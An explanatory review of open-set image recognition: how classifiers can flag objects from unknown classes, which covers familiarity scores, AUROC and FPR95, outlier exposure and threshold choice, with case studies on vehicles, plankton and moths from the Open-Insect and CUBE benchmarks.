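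The study measures the effect of changing appearance. Its two labels stayed the same for a century while hairstyles, clothes and image quality changed, and the test included no new classes. It is therefore relevant to a recogniser that must keep calling restyled vehicles "car", but it doesn't show what happens when a car needs a label that doesn't exist. The 14-point drop is an average that includes gaps of several decades, so it isn't an annual rate. A car recogniser might lose accuracy faster or more slowly, depending on how much manufacturers change each generation.

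### A test on the streets of Austin

Li and colleagues built a prototype that uses phone videos to help the authorities identify speeding drivers. It tries to read the number plate, and estimates the car's colour, make and model in case the plate is illegible. The researchers first trained the classifier on VMMRdb, which only covers vehicles up to 2016. They then replaced its final layer with one for 100 labels, the most-used vehicles in a 2017 survey of American households, and trained that layer on pictures from the internet.

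In a daylight test on 148 vehicles in Austin, Texas, the system's top three suggestions included the correct make for 48.6% of the vehicles and the correct make and model for only 16.9%.

An old label set may have caused the errors, but the test doesn't establish this. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the 148 vehicles had a correct label available, or how many were newer than the training pictures. Some vehicles without a label may have been old but unpopular. The videos were short and sometimes blurred, and 47 of the plates were unreadable. To find the share of errors due to new vehicles, the researchers would have to separate vehicles with a label from those without one, then compare older and newer vehicles in videos of similar quality.

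Investigating an accident or a wrongful fine requires the same care. If a driving system fails to brake for an unusual new lorry, the cause may be the lorry's design, glare, a dirty lens or a fault in the brakes. Investigators would need to know what the training data contained, and ideally whether the system recognised an older lorry in the same position.

A missing label could have quite serious consequences in police work. Lima and colleagues suggest comparing the recognised make and model with the official record for the number plate, so that each can expose errors in the other. The comparison can also reveal a stolen plate, since the car would not match its record. But if a driver buys a model released after the classifier was trained, the classifier has to label it as some older car. That label will never match the record, so the police may suspect the owner of theft each time the car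 passes a camera. They could avoid this error fairly easily by having the software first check whether the model on the record is in the classifier's label set.

### Construction machines

Li and Hoiem gave the example of a construction equipment recogniser that encounters machines released after it was trained. None of the experiments above included excavators or bulldozers, so they give no error rate for this case. The results for cars are a poor substitute. A car recogniser usually has to distinguish hundreds of models with similar bodies, while a recogniser on a building site may only need to tell an excavator from a wheel loader. That should make a new machine easier to label correctly than a new car. But operators can change the attachment on an excavator's arm, and an unfamiliar attachment might cause more errors than a new radiator grille does.

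A direct test would need pictures labelled with each machine's release year, manufacturer and site. Researchers would have to photograph older and newer machines at the same sites with the same cameras, and score recognition of the machine's type separately from recognition of its exact model.

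## How can a system notice that an image belongs to no known class?

A system can score how familiar each image looks and leave those that score too low unnamed. This is the usual approach to open-set recognition, the task of naming known classes correctly while rejecting images of unknown ones. Police software that did this well would return "unknown model" for a car released after the software was trained.

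Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, write the rule as

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} \text{accept} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \lambda \\ \text{reject} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where S(x) is the familiarity score of image x and λ is the rejection threshold. Developers can add many such scores to a classifier they have already trained, so trying them costs little.

### Scores computed from the classifier's output

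The simplest familiarity score is the classifier's confidence, measured as its highest softmax probability. This score relies on the classifier spreading probability across several labels when an image belongs to an unknown class, so it misses any such image that the classifier confidently assigns to a known class.

The highest raw score, max s_k, skips the softmax step and so keeps the overall level of the scores. It assumes that an unknown object will match every label weakly. The energy score combines the raw scores of all K labels:

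$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = T \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k/T}$$

T is a temperature, often set to 1. When one label's raw score is far above the rest, the result is almost equal to that score. Researchers define energy as the negative of this result, so a familiar image has low energy. Using energy to detect unknown objects relies on the assumption that they provide little total evidence for the labels.

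The table uses invented numbers to apply the three scores to the recogniser with labels for excavator, wheel loader and bulldozer. A backhoe loader has a digging arm at one end and a loader's bucket at the other.

| Image | Raw scores | Highest softmax | Highest raw score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar excavator | 9, 3, 2 | 99.7% | 9 | 9.0 |
| Machine that matches every label badly | −1, −7, −8 | 99.7% | −1 | −1.0 |
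| Backhoe loader | 9, 9, 2 | 50.0% | 9 | 9.7 |

A threshold on the softmax probability could reject the backhoe loader but not the badly matching machine. A threshold on the raw score or the energy score could reject the badly matching machine but not the backhoe loader, which has a higher energy score than the real excavator. If a concrete pump gets raw scores of 9, 3 and 2, all three thresholds will accept it. *CORE* (2026) calls this a fundamental blind spot of scores that depend only on the classifier's output.

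### Distance to the training images

Developers can also measure how far an image's embedding lies from those of the training images. The nearest-neighbour distance is

$$d_k(x) = \lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

where z(x) is the embedding of the new image and z₍k₎ is the k-th closest training embedding. The system rejects the image if the distance is too large. *The Importance of Metric Learning for Robotic Vision* (2019) states the assumption behind this score, which is that most images of a known class will lie near training images of that class. Cheaper versions compare the image with one average embedding per class. The Mahalanobis distance also allows for the embeddings being more spread out in some directions than in others.

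A distance score can reject a machine whose embedding is far from those of all the training images, even if its softmax probability is 99.7%, but it will miss a concrete pump whose embedding falls among those of excavators. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that such methods consistently miss objects that are novel in features the network does not capture well.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) applies a nearest-neighbour method to the classifier's full list of raw scores. An image that the classifier labels as a handwritten 2 may have a normal score for "2" but unusual scores for "0" and "8". A method that uses only the highest score would miss this.

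### AUROC and FPR95

To compare scoring methods, researchers need a test set with both known and unknown classes. At each threshold, they measure the share of known images that the system accepts (the true-positive rate) and the share of unknown images that it accepts (the false-positive rate). The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the first rate against the second across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random known image scores higher than a random unknown one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

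FPR95 is the share of unknown images that a system accepts as known when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known images, so lower is better.

A detector can have a high AUROC but a poor FPR95. If the scores of known and unknown images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 90% corresponds to an FPR95 of about 43%. An FPR95 of 30% would require an AUROC of about 94%.

AUROC also doesn't measure whether the system names accepted images correctly. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) therefore discourage its use. They prefer to report the share of known images that a system both accepts and names correctly when it accepts a fixed share of unknown ones. In their hardest test, an ordinary network without a threshold named 77.7% of known images correctly. With a threshold on the softmax probability set to accept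 10% of unknown images, it accepted and correctly named 54.0% of known ones.

### Training with images of other classes

Developers can collect auxiliary images of classes outside the label set and train the network to be unsure about them, a method known as outlier exposure. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the training penalty, which with K labels amounts to

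$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\left[-\ln p_y(x)\right]}_{\text{name known classes correctly}} + \;\alpha\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p_k(x')\right]}_{\text{be unsure about the rest}}$$

The added term is lowest when the network gives all K labels the same probability, and α sets the term's weight. Hein and colleagues trained with noise for the same purpose. Another option is to train the network with an extra label for "something else".

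Both methods assume that the auxiliary images resemble the images of unknown classes that the system will meet in use. Bisgin and colleagues tested this by dividing ImageNet in three different ways into known, auxiliary and unknown classes. They trained the networks on the known and auxiliary classes but not the unknown ones. The table shows the AUROC of the highest softmax probability, first for ordinary training and then for training that pushes the network towards equal probabilities on auxiliary images.

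| Known classes | Unknown classes | New images of auxiliary classes | Images of unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Devices, vehicles, food and the like | 78.1% → 99.3% | 88.1% → 96.6% |
| Some hunting dogs | Other four-legged animals | 70.2% → 91.8% | 77.3% → 81.8% |
| A mixture | Classes similar to the known ones | 73.6% → 91.2% | 80.1% → 83.4% |

The networks became much better at rejecting the auxiliary classes, but most of the gain did not carry over to unknown classes that resembled known ones. Training the networks to give auxiliary images an extra label worked worse in nearly every comparison than training them to assign those images equal probabilities across the known classes.

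Li and colleagues show that an extra label for unknown classes can miss images that resemble a known class. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The network rejected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Developers who have no auxiliary images can use some of their own classes as stand-ins for unknown ones. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, withheld some known classes, trained a classifier on the rest, and used its outputs on the withheld classes to train a detector of unknown images. They then applied the detector to a classifier trained on all the classes. The detector relied partly on whether the classifier's answer changed when they flipped, blurred or otherwise altered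 the image. For a plant app, this method would provide realistic examples of unfamiliar plants, but only of kinds the developers had already photographed.

### Setting a threshold on known images

Developers commonly set the threshold using only images of known classes. For example, a developer with 2,000 photographs of known species held back from training can sort them by familiarity score and put the threshold just above the 100 lowest scores. The system then accepts the other 1,900, or 95%.

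This calculation uses no unknown species, so the same threshold could accept 2% of one unknown group and 90% of another. Testing it on 500 foreign orchids would measure the acceptance rate for those orchids but not for foreign oaks. Even the 95% holds only while the known plants that users photograph score like the held-back ones, and it may fall in fog or with a worse camera.

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that putting a threshold on softmax probabilities somewhat improves open-set recognition but does not meet the formal definition of the task. Mahdavi and Carvalho attribute this to the threshold's failure to limit open-space risk. The mobile crane in the earlier example scored above every real excavator, so any threshold that accepts the excavators would also accept the crane.

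### Why the share of unknown images matters

FPR95 doesn't tell a user how many of the accepted names are wrong, because that also depends on how many unknown objects people photograph. If a system accepts a share a of known images and a share b of unknown ones, and unknown images make up a share π of everything it receives, their share of the accepted images is

$$\frac{\pi b}{\pi b + (1-\pi)a}$$

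The table takes an illustrative system that accepts 95% of known images and 30% of unknown ones, which means an FPR95 of 30%.

| Unknown share of all images | Unknown share of accepted images | Unknown share of rejected images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 12% |
| 10% | 3% | 61% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 49% | 98% |

When 10% of the images in the stream are unknown, nearly all the images the system accepts belong to known classes, and the threshold works tolerably well. If that share rises to 75%, with the same system and the same AUROC, about half of the accepted images belong to no known class, so any label the classifier gives them is wrong.

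When unknown classes are rare, most of the rejected images can still show known classes. If 100 out of 10,000 images show unknown classes, the system rejects 70 of them along with 495 images of known classes. An expert checking the rejected images would find that only about one in eight shows an unknown class. A stricter threshold would catch more of the 100, but it would also send the expert more images of known plants.

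According to *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023), researchers typically test with equal numbers of known and novel images. This is convenient for comparing scores, but the proportions in actual use may be very different. The Belgian team had the same problem in the 2016 plant contest, where its best threshold changed with the share of unknown plants.

### Choosing a threshold for plankton counts

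The right threshold also depends on how people use the answers. Ecologists who monitor plankton care less about any one image than about how common each group is. *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the usual thresholds keep these abundance estimates accurate.

They withheld some classes from each of three collections of plankton images. The withheld classes included organisms and debris such as bubbles, fibres and beads. For each collection, they kept the pretrained network DINOv2 unchanged and trained a final layer on top of it using the known classes.

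| Collection | Images | Known classes | Withheld organisms | Withheld debris and other objects | Accuracy on known classes | Unknown images above 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZooScan, Baltic Sea | 22,753 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 96.6% | 28.0% |
| IFCB, Baltic Sea | 63,074 | 41 | 8 | 1 | 96.4% | 50.4% |
| ZooLake, Switzerland | 17,940 | 19 | 10 | 6 | 97.6% | 38.5% |

High accuracy on known classes did not prevent confident errors on unknown ones. These errors were concentrated in particular classes. On ZooScan, for example, the classifier labelled most bivalves as gastropods, the group that includes snails, so a sample full of bivalves would look like a sudden increase in gastropods.

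Chen and colleagues then drew 500 images at a time to form artificial communities of known composition. They measured the distortion of each estimate as

$$\text{distortion} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K+1} |\hat{p}_i - p_i|$$

where p_i is the true share of class i, p̂_i is the estimated share, and the extra class is "unknown". If a community is 60% copepods, 20% gastropods and 20% unknown, and the system reports 60%, 35% and 5%, the distortion is 0.15.

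The table gives the average distortion for three ways of setting a threshold on the highest softmax probability. Chen and colleagues set each threshold on validation data and measured the distortion on test communities.

| Threshold chosen to | ZooScan | IFCB | ZooLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 95% of known images | 0.135 | 0.154 | 0.121 |
| Reject 95% of unknown images | 0.695 | 0.424 | 0.522 |
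| Minimise distortion in validation communities | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.120 |

Trying to reject 95% of unknown images had by far the worst effect, because it also rejected huge numbers of known organisms. On ZooScan, it overestimated the share of unknown images by about 70 percentage points. An ecologist relying on that estimate would conclude that common species had almost vanished.

Choosing the threshold by its effect on the community worked modestly better than accepting 95% of known images, with hardly any improvement on ZooLake. Changing the score helped more on ZooLake. The best version of distance to the class averages reduced the distortion there to 0.091, even though the highest softmax probability had the best AUROC on all three collections (88% to 92%).

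The method needs validation communities that resemble those it will be used on. In one ZooScan test, thresholds chosen on validation communities that were about 10% unknown worked poorly on test communities that were 71% unknown and dominated by one withheld organism. The usual thresholds did better than the method's when debris made up 20% or 40% of a community, because the validation communities had not included that debris. All the communities came from resampled images, so the study doesn't show how the method would perform in a real monitoring programme.

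### Does any score win consistently?

No score has been consistently best in recent large comparisons. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 scores on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways, using eight sets of unknown images. The best score, SCALE, which adjusts the network's internal activations before computing an energy score, had an average rank of only 5.15 out of 21. It did especially well on the version with standard training, which researchers often use to develop such scores, but its performance varied widely on the others.

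The kind of unknown image accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the match between score and training method for another 21%. More accurate networks were not reliably better at rejecting unknown images. AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, and then fell slightly.

Krumpl and colleagues recommend distance scores and scores based on feature statistics for networks with heavily modified training, because these scores are more stable. However, the team tested only one network design in detail. *CORE* reports that distance scores vary more between network designs than any other type of score, while scores from the classifier's output are the most consistent. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a collection of 3.1 million images, found that all the methods it tested were highly sensitive to the network design and to how finely the labels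 divided the objects. Bisgin and colleagues also found no method that was clearly best when unknown classes closely resembled known ones.

A developer therefore has to compare several scores on the actual recogniser, using classes that were left out of training and resemble the new ones expected in use. A ranking from a general benchmark can at best help choose which scores to compare.

### Do the scores measure novelty at all?

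Li and colleagues argue that these methods measure the wrong things. A low softmax probability means the classifier is undecided between its labels, and a large distance means the features are unusual. The classifier may be undecided about an object from a known class that has unusual features, and it may confidently label an object from an unknown class whose features are typical.

In one test, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. A distance score separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. The network had not needed to learn during training what distinguishes a dog from a cat. In a larger test with 14 networks trained on ImageNet, scores based on the classifier's output had an average FPR95 above 60%. When ordinary ImageNet photographs contained several objects, the classifier's output was understandably split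 between them, and the scores distinguished these photographs from unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

The same objection applies to using disagreement between the networks in an ensemble to detect unknown classes. More training data makes the networks agree more closely, but it doesn't reduce the number of unknown classes in the world.

To see how well unknown images could be detected, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on embeddings of both known and unknown images, which a developer couldn't do for a class that nobody has anticipated. The classifier usually beat the practical scores, so the embeddings contained information that those scores didn't use. Keeping only the most useful directions in the embeddings raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of unknown images made detection worse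 on others.

Several later results answer part of the criticism that these scores confuse unfamiliar images with images that are merely hard to classify. Krumpl and colleagues compared unknown images separately with known images that the network had classified correctly and with known images that it had misclassified. The AUROC of the highest softmax probability was 90.7% in the first comparison but 67.7% in the second. Nearest-neighbour distance fell only from 89.1% to 84.0%, and GRAM, a score based on statistics from several layers of the network, stayed at 89.7%. The criticism therefore applies much more to the softmax probability than to GRAM.

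Some apparent failures also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that one benchmark had listed a trained class among the unknown ones. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper still found a gap between practical scores and a detector with access to unknown images, as Li and colleagues had.

In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that small weights in a network's final layer suppress features that don't help to separate the known classes but could reveal an unknown one. To detect unknown classes, they score each image using its features both before and after this suppression, and they report significantly better results than earlier methods. The score can only use features that the network computes.

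*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) found that detection gains on two benchmarks shrank when the set of unknown images used for testing was held out. This happened with every set, which suggests that part of the reported gain came from recognising a particular dataset.

The criticism seems right that a score computed from known classes alone can't guarantee the rejection of every image from an unknown class. But the scores are still useful. An AUROC of about 90% on plankton is a real improvement on accepting every image, as long as nobody treats an accepted image as verified.

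### New subtypes that the system should accept

A recogniser should accept a new excavator model as an excavator, but none of these scores distinguishes an image of a new class from an image of a new subtype of a known class. Mahdavi and Carvalho warn that a threshold may reject an image that differs only slightly from what the network learned.

Suppose a threshold accepts 95% of familiar excavators, 80% of new excavator models and 30% of concrete pumps, and that each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width. If the developer raises the threshold until it accepts only 10% of the pumps, it will accept 81% of the familiar excavators and 53% of the new ones, so owners of the new models would lose the most correct answers.

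Training with auxiliary images can make this worse. In Li and colleagues' tests, outlier exposure lowered a network's accuracy by more than 10% on images whose appearance had been changed but whose labels still applied. The tests did not include new subtypes, but a network trained to give low confidence on unfamiliar things may also do so on a new type of excavator.

Standard benchmarks rarely reveal this problem. Krumpl and colleagues, for instance, took all their unknown images from classes outside the label set, so every rejection of an unfamiliar object counted as a success. A fairer test of a system that recognises machines would also include excavator models withheld from training and count each rejection of one as an error.

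## How well does detection work when a new species resembles a known one?

A new species that resembles a known one often goes undetected. In a large test on moths, a plain softmax score ranked a known moth as more familiar than an unknown moth from the same region only 86% to 87% of the time. A method published in October 2026 reaches 96% in one of the test's three regions, using photographs of several thousand other moth species.

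### How Open-Insect simulates new species

*Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on moths because ultraviolet light attracts them to automatic cameras and experts can often identify the species from a picture. Entomologists have yet to describe over 80% of insect species, so a recogniser used to monitor moths will probably receive images of some that nobody has named.

Photographs of truly new species are scarce, so the researchers mostly used described species as stand-ins. For each region, they tested three kinds of unknown class:

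- Local moths stand in for new species. The researchers extended each region by 1 degree of latitude and 3 degrees of longitude, then took the species recorded there that were not among the known classes.
- Non-local moths stand in for introduced species. All 4,662 of them occur in Australia, which is far from the three regions.
- Non-moths are other insects and some arachnids that may land in front of the camera.

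| Region | Known species | Training images | Unknown local species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern North America | 2,497 | 870,336 | 617 |
| Western Europe | 2,603 | 1,177,125 | 458 |
| Central America | 636 | 72,188 | 1,724 |

The team also collected 197 pictures of 133 unknown species on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. They consider 59 of these species likely to be new to science because the moths' DNA barcodes differ by more than 1.5% from the closest match in a reference database. A DNA barcode is a short stretch of DNA that biologists use to tell species apart.

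### Thirty-eight methods

Chen and colleagues tested 36 existing methods and two of their own. Twenty-six of the 38 compute a score from an already trained network, six change how the network trains on known species, and six add auxiliary images. The main tests used ResNet-50 networks. The table gives the AUROC on local moths for some of the methods.

| Method | Northeastern North America | Western Europe | Central America |
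|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 86.7% | 86.0% | 86.7% |
| Highest raw score | 73.8% | 70.7% | 86.5% |
| Energy score | 72.8% | 69.7% | 85.3% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 64.3% | 67.3% | 80.9% |
| Outlier exposure | 79.8% | 75.4% | 89.5% |
| Energy-based training with auxiliary moths | 87.4% | 84.6% | 90.0% |

No other score computed from a trained network beat the softmax probability on local moths by more than about 0.1 points. This is surprising because the energy score uses information that softmax discards. In the two regions with the most training data, the energy score's AUROC was 13 to 16 points lower than that of the softmax probability.

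Results for nearest-neighbour distance varied widely between networks, which the averages don't show. Three networks trained in the same way for North America scored 76.6%, 39.5% and 76.9%. The second score is worse than chance, so with that network the method generally rated unknown moths as more familiar than known ones.

At an AUROC of 86.7%, a threshold that accepts 95% of the known moths would still accept about 53% of the unknown local ones, assuming the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

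The researchers also checked whether the network was relying on the background instead of the moth. On a subset of Central American pictures, the softmax score's AUROC was 80.0%. It fell to 46.6% when they painted over the moth and to 76.0% when they painted over the background, so the network was mostly using the moth.

### Geographic and taxonomic closeness

Local moths were harder to detect than Australian ones in every region. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that neighbouring species are more often close relatives. The table compares the softmax score's AUROC with the share of unknown species in the same genus as a known one.

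| Region | AUROC, local moths | AUROC, Australian moths | AUROC, non-moths | Local species in a known genus | Australian species in a known genus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern North America | 86.7% | 93.6% | 94.3% | 75% | 12% |
| Western Europe | 86.0% | 93.2% | 94.5% | 71% | 17% |
| Central America | 86.7% | 88.0% | 89.0% | 45% | 3% |

This agrees with earlier work on birds. In *Open-Set Recognition* (2021), the harder unknown classes shared more visible features, such as foot colour or bill shape, with the known ones.

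The Central American results fit this explanation less well. Hardly any of the Australian moths share a genus with a species the Central American network was trained on, yet the softmax score detected them only slightly better than local ones. It also did comparatively badly on non-moths. This network had less than a tenth of the training images the others had, which may have lowered its scores for many known moths too. Relatedness seems to matter, but a poorly trained network can be bad at detecting even distant relatives.

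A cleaner test would keep the location constant and vary only how closely the new species is related to the known ones. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, a 2024 paper, sorted unknown birds and insects into seven levels of taxonomic distance from the known classes. It found that the best score for detecting unknowns depends on that distance.

### How much auxiliary moths help

The auxiliary images in Open-Insect show moth species from around the world that are in neither the known nor the unknown groups. There are 8,000 species for each of the two northern regions and 4,000 for Central America, with 20 training images per species. Open-Insect excludes any genus that occurs among the unknown species but not the known ones. Otherwise a network could have learned to reject the whole genus, which would have inflated its score.

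In Central America, training with auxiliary moths raised the best AUROC on local moths by about 3 points over the best result from scoring an already trained network. The gain was only 0.6 points in North America, and there was none in Western Europe. Outlier exposure was 7 points worse than the plain softmax score in North America and 11 points worse in Western Europe. Chen and colleagues trained each of these methods only once per region, so small differences may be due to chance.

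The auxiliary images also worked better when they resembled the unknown species. Replacing the moth images with TinyImageNet, a general collection of small photographs, lowered the AUROC in Central America from 90.1% to 85.3% on local moths but raised it from 91.3% to 93.9% on non-moths. Spreading the same total of 80,000 images over more species also improved detection of local moths.

NovelBranch, one of the team's own methods, adds a second output layer to the network during training, with one extra label for all the auxiliary moths. The detection score still comes from the original layer. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, NovelBranch reached 92.1% on local moths in Central America, the best result in the paper for that group.

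### CUBE: a boundary around each known species

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CUBE* that unknown insects should not be treated as one large group that looks unlike everything known, because a difficult unknown moth may look very much like one particular known species. Most of these methods do treat the unknown that way, but CUBE learns a separate boundary for each known species.

During training, CUBE stores several typical embeddings for each known species. It compares every auxiliary moth with them to find the few known species most likely to absorb it, and trains the network to give those species less probability. It also gives each known species c a second score, the exit score u_c, which should be high for look-alikes. With s_c as the ordinary score, the probability that a picture shows a look-alike of species c is

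$$\pi_c = \frac{e^{u_c}}{e^{s_c} + e^{u_c}}$$

Suppose a moth gets an ordinary score of 9 for one species and at most 3 for any other. The softmax confidence could then be over 99%. If the exit score for the same species is 4, the look-alike probability is below 1%. But if the exit score is 11, the probability rises to 88%, which is a reason to reject the name.

CUBE adds two checks after training. It keeps the average embedding of each auxiliary species and tests whether a new picture lies closer to one of those than to the predicted species. A separate model, trained on biological images and text, checks whether the predicted species, genus and family names match the picture. CUBE then applies a threshold to the combined evidence to decide whether to reject the moth. A variant called CUBE-E also uses where the picture was taken.

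CUBE-E achieved the headline figures of 98.4% mean AUROC and 95.2% accuracy on known species. Both are for Central America only, and the mean AUROC includes the two easier kinds of unknown. Every method in the table uses ConvNeXt-T, a newer network than ResNet-50.

| Method | AUROC, local moths | AUROC, Australian moths | AUROC, non-moths | Accuracy on known species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known species only | 92.9% | 94.7% | 96.7% | 93.7% |
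| Extended (from Open-Insect) | 95.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| CUBE | 95.8% | 98.7% | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| CUBE-E | 96.0% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Without location, CUBE's mean is about 97.9%. On local moths, it beats Extended, Chen and colleagues' other proposed method, which gives each auxiliary species its own label during training, by only 0.8 points. Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random starting points and found the difference statistically significant. Results had already improved much more without auxiliary moths, from 86.7% for the softmax score in the original benchmark to 92.9% with the newer network and larger images.

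The gain from location on Australian moths might not carry over to an Australian moth that had reached Panama. Most pictures of those moths presumably come from Australia, so their coordinates reveal them as unknown species, but a moth photographed in Panama would have Panamanian coordinates. On the island pictures, where location is less likely to reveal an unknown species, CUBE-E scored 95.7% and plain CUBE 96.1%.

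### Would the auxiliary species be available?

CUBE's 4,000 auxiliary moth species can come from any region, which makes it more practical for poorly studied places. Developers could also add species from neighbouring countries that the benchmark had to reserve for testing. The pictures must be labelled by species, because CUBE computes an average for each auxiliary species.

Moths are a favourable case because many species have been photographed. Open-Insect started from a list of 46,983 accepted moth species and, after cleaning, had at least five usable images for 28,388 of them. Developers working on tiny flies or deep-sea animals may not find thousands of related species with 20 named photographs each. Even for moths, the available species may not include any that resemble a region's undiscovered ones, and a model can misplace a boundary where no auxiliary species helps to locate it.

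Tan and colleagues tested CUBE only on Central America and the island pictures, not on North America or Western Europe, where auxiliary moths had added little or nothing in the original benchmark. The results therefore support using CUBE for a region with few known species, but do not show whether it would help where developers already have a million training images.

### Wildlife in South Africa and Sweden

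In *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (October 2025), Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues report higher scores for larger animals than Open-Insect did for insects, but their unknown animals resemble the known ones less than Open-Insect's do. They trained one classifier on 10 classes of South African animals and another on 18 classes found in Sweden. They chose the unknown animals, including zebras, giraffes and impalas, for visual similarity.

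The method compares two sets of probabilities for each picture, one from the classifier and one based on the distances between the picture's embedding and the average embedding of each class. The animal is more likely to be unknown if the two sets disagree or if the probability is spread over many classes.

| Score | AUROC, South African classes | AUROC, Swedish classes |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 93.1% | 91.2% |
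| Agreement method | 93.4% | 95.4% |
| PostMax | 94.2% | 80.6% |
| NNGuide | 92.9% | 97.8% |
| SCALE | 60.7% | 45.8% |

The agreement method's advantage is consistency, since PostMax and NNGuide each won only one of the two tests. SCALE, which had the best average rank in the comparison by Krumpl and colleagues, did worst in both. On the South African classes, the agreement method was only 0.3 points ahead of plain softmax.

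Huo and colleagues' idea of similarity is fairly loose. They note that a giraffe's spots can resemble a leopard's in some light and that a hippo's outline may resemble a rhino's, but these animals are much easier to tell apart than two moths of one genus. Many of the known classes are also broad groups, such as "bird" or "deer". The Swedish test used mostly the same African animals as unknowns, so it doesn't show how the classifier would treat a new deer in a Swedish forest.

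The "unknown" animals may not have been new to the network either. Huo and colleagues built their classifiers on BioCLIP-2, a model trained on a vast collection of pictures of living things, and took some of their images from a related collection. BioCLIP-2 had probably learned from pictures of zebras and giraffes, even though the final classifiers had no labels for them. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* trained its networks from scratch to avoid this problem.

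### From curated photographs to camera traps

Open-Insect's images are mostly sharp photographs of living moths and museum specimens. Automatic field cameras, known as camera traps, take much worse pictures. *Insect Identification in the Wild* (Jain, Cunha and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this difference in quality affects the recognition of known species, using AMI, the dataset Open-Insect builds on.

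Researchers trained networks on about 2.5 million curated moth photographs and tested them on pictures from 22 camera stations in five countries. ConvNeXt-B, one of these networks, correctly identified 91.7% of curated North American photographs of the species that appeared in the traps, but only 76.8% of the trap pictures. In Western Europe, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 82.9%. The correct label was available for all these moths, so the drop in accuracy came from conditions such as blur, poor light, overlapping insects and small size.

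Larger input images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on curated North American photographs from 89.4% to 93.0% but lowered it on camera-trap pictures from 71.9% to 68.4%. Randomly shrinking some training images, so that the network learned to handle low resolution, raised accuracy on the camera-trap pictures by 4 to 7 percentage points.

The traps also photographed 16 species that were missing from the training data, but Jain and colleagues removed them from the evaluation. AMI therefore tests known species in poor pictures and leaves out unknown species, which Open-Insect tests using good pictures. A real monitoring station has to handle unknown species and poor pictures together, and a novelty score that is higher for blurry images could lead it to reject many ordinary moths.

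Some field projects reduce the problem by using broader labels. *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery* (2026) sorts about a million camera trap images from Germany into a hierarchy of only 34 classes. *Insect detect*, which describes a home-built camera trap, explains that such a system can place a new species in the right family or order if it resembles other members of that group. However, the ecologist then doesn't learn that the species is new.

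### Simulated and real unknown species

Researchers can simulate new species by holding described ones back from training. Described species are plentiful and have reliable names, so researchers can compare dozens of methods and see how scores change with relatedness to the training species. But these tests include only species that somebody has already recognised, described and photographed. An undescribed moth may have escaped notice because it looks almost the same as a known one, in which case the simulation is too easy. It may also be distinctive but live where no entomologist has looked.

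To test the methods on the Panamanian pictures, Chen and colleagues set thresholds that flagged at most 5% of known moths as unknown, then measured how many of the island's unknown moths each method caught. Methods that did well on the simulated local species also tended to do well on these pictures. This is good evidence that the benchmark ranks methods sensibly, but even the top-ranked methods could miss many unknown moths.

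In Tan and colleagues' tests, most methods scored slightly higher on the island moths than on the simulated ones. The island species may be no harder to detect than the simulated ones, but their pictures come from a separate field collection, so the methods may partly be picking up differences in photographic style. Pictures of known moths, taken on the island with the same equipment, would help distinguish the two explanations.

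The field sample is also small, with about 1.5 pictures per species, and only 59 of its 133 species are likely to be undescribed. That count is based on a DNA threshold rather than formal description. *Performance and Limitations of Out‐Of‐Distribution Detection for Insect DNA Barcoding* notes that researchers have seldom systematically tested how well barcoding detects species missing from a reference database.

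A species can also be unknown to a recogniser but known to biologists. *DeepTaxon* (2026) describes a system that calls a species novel when its reference images lack enough evidence to identify the species. By that definition, a common moth is novel if nobody has added a picture of it. *TerraIncognita* (2025), another insect benchmark, accordingly calls the Panamanian species only "likely undescribed".

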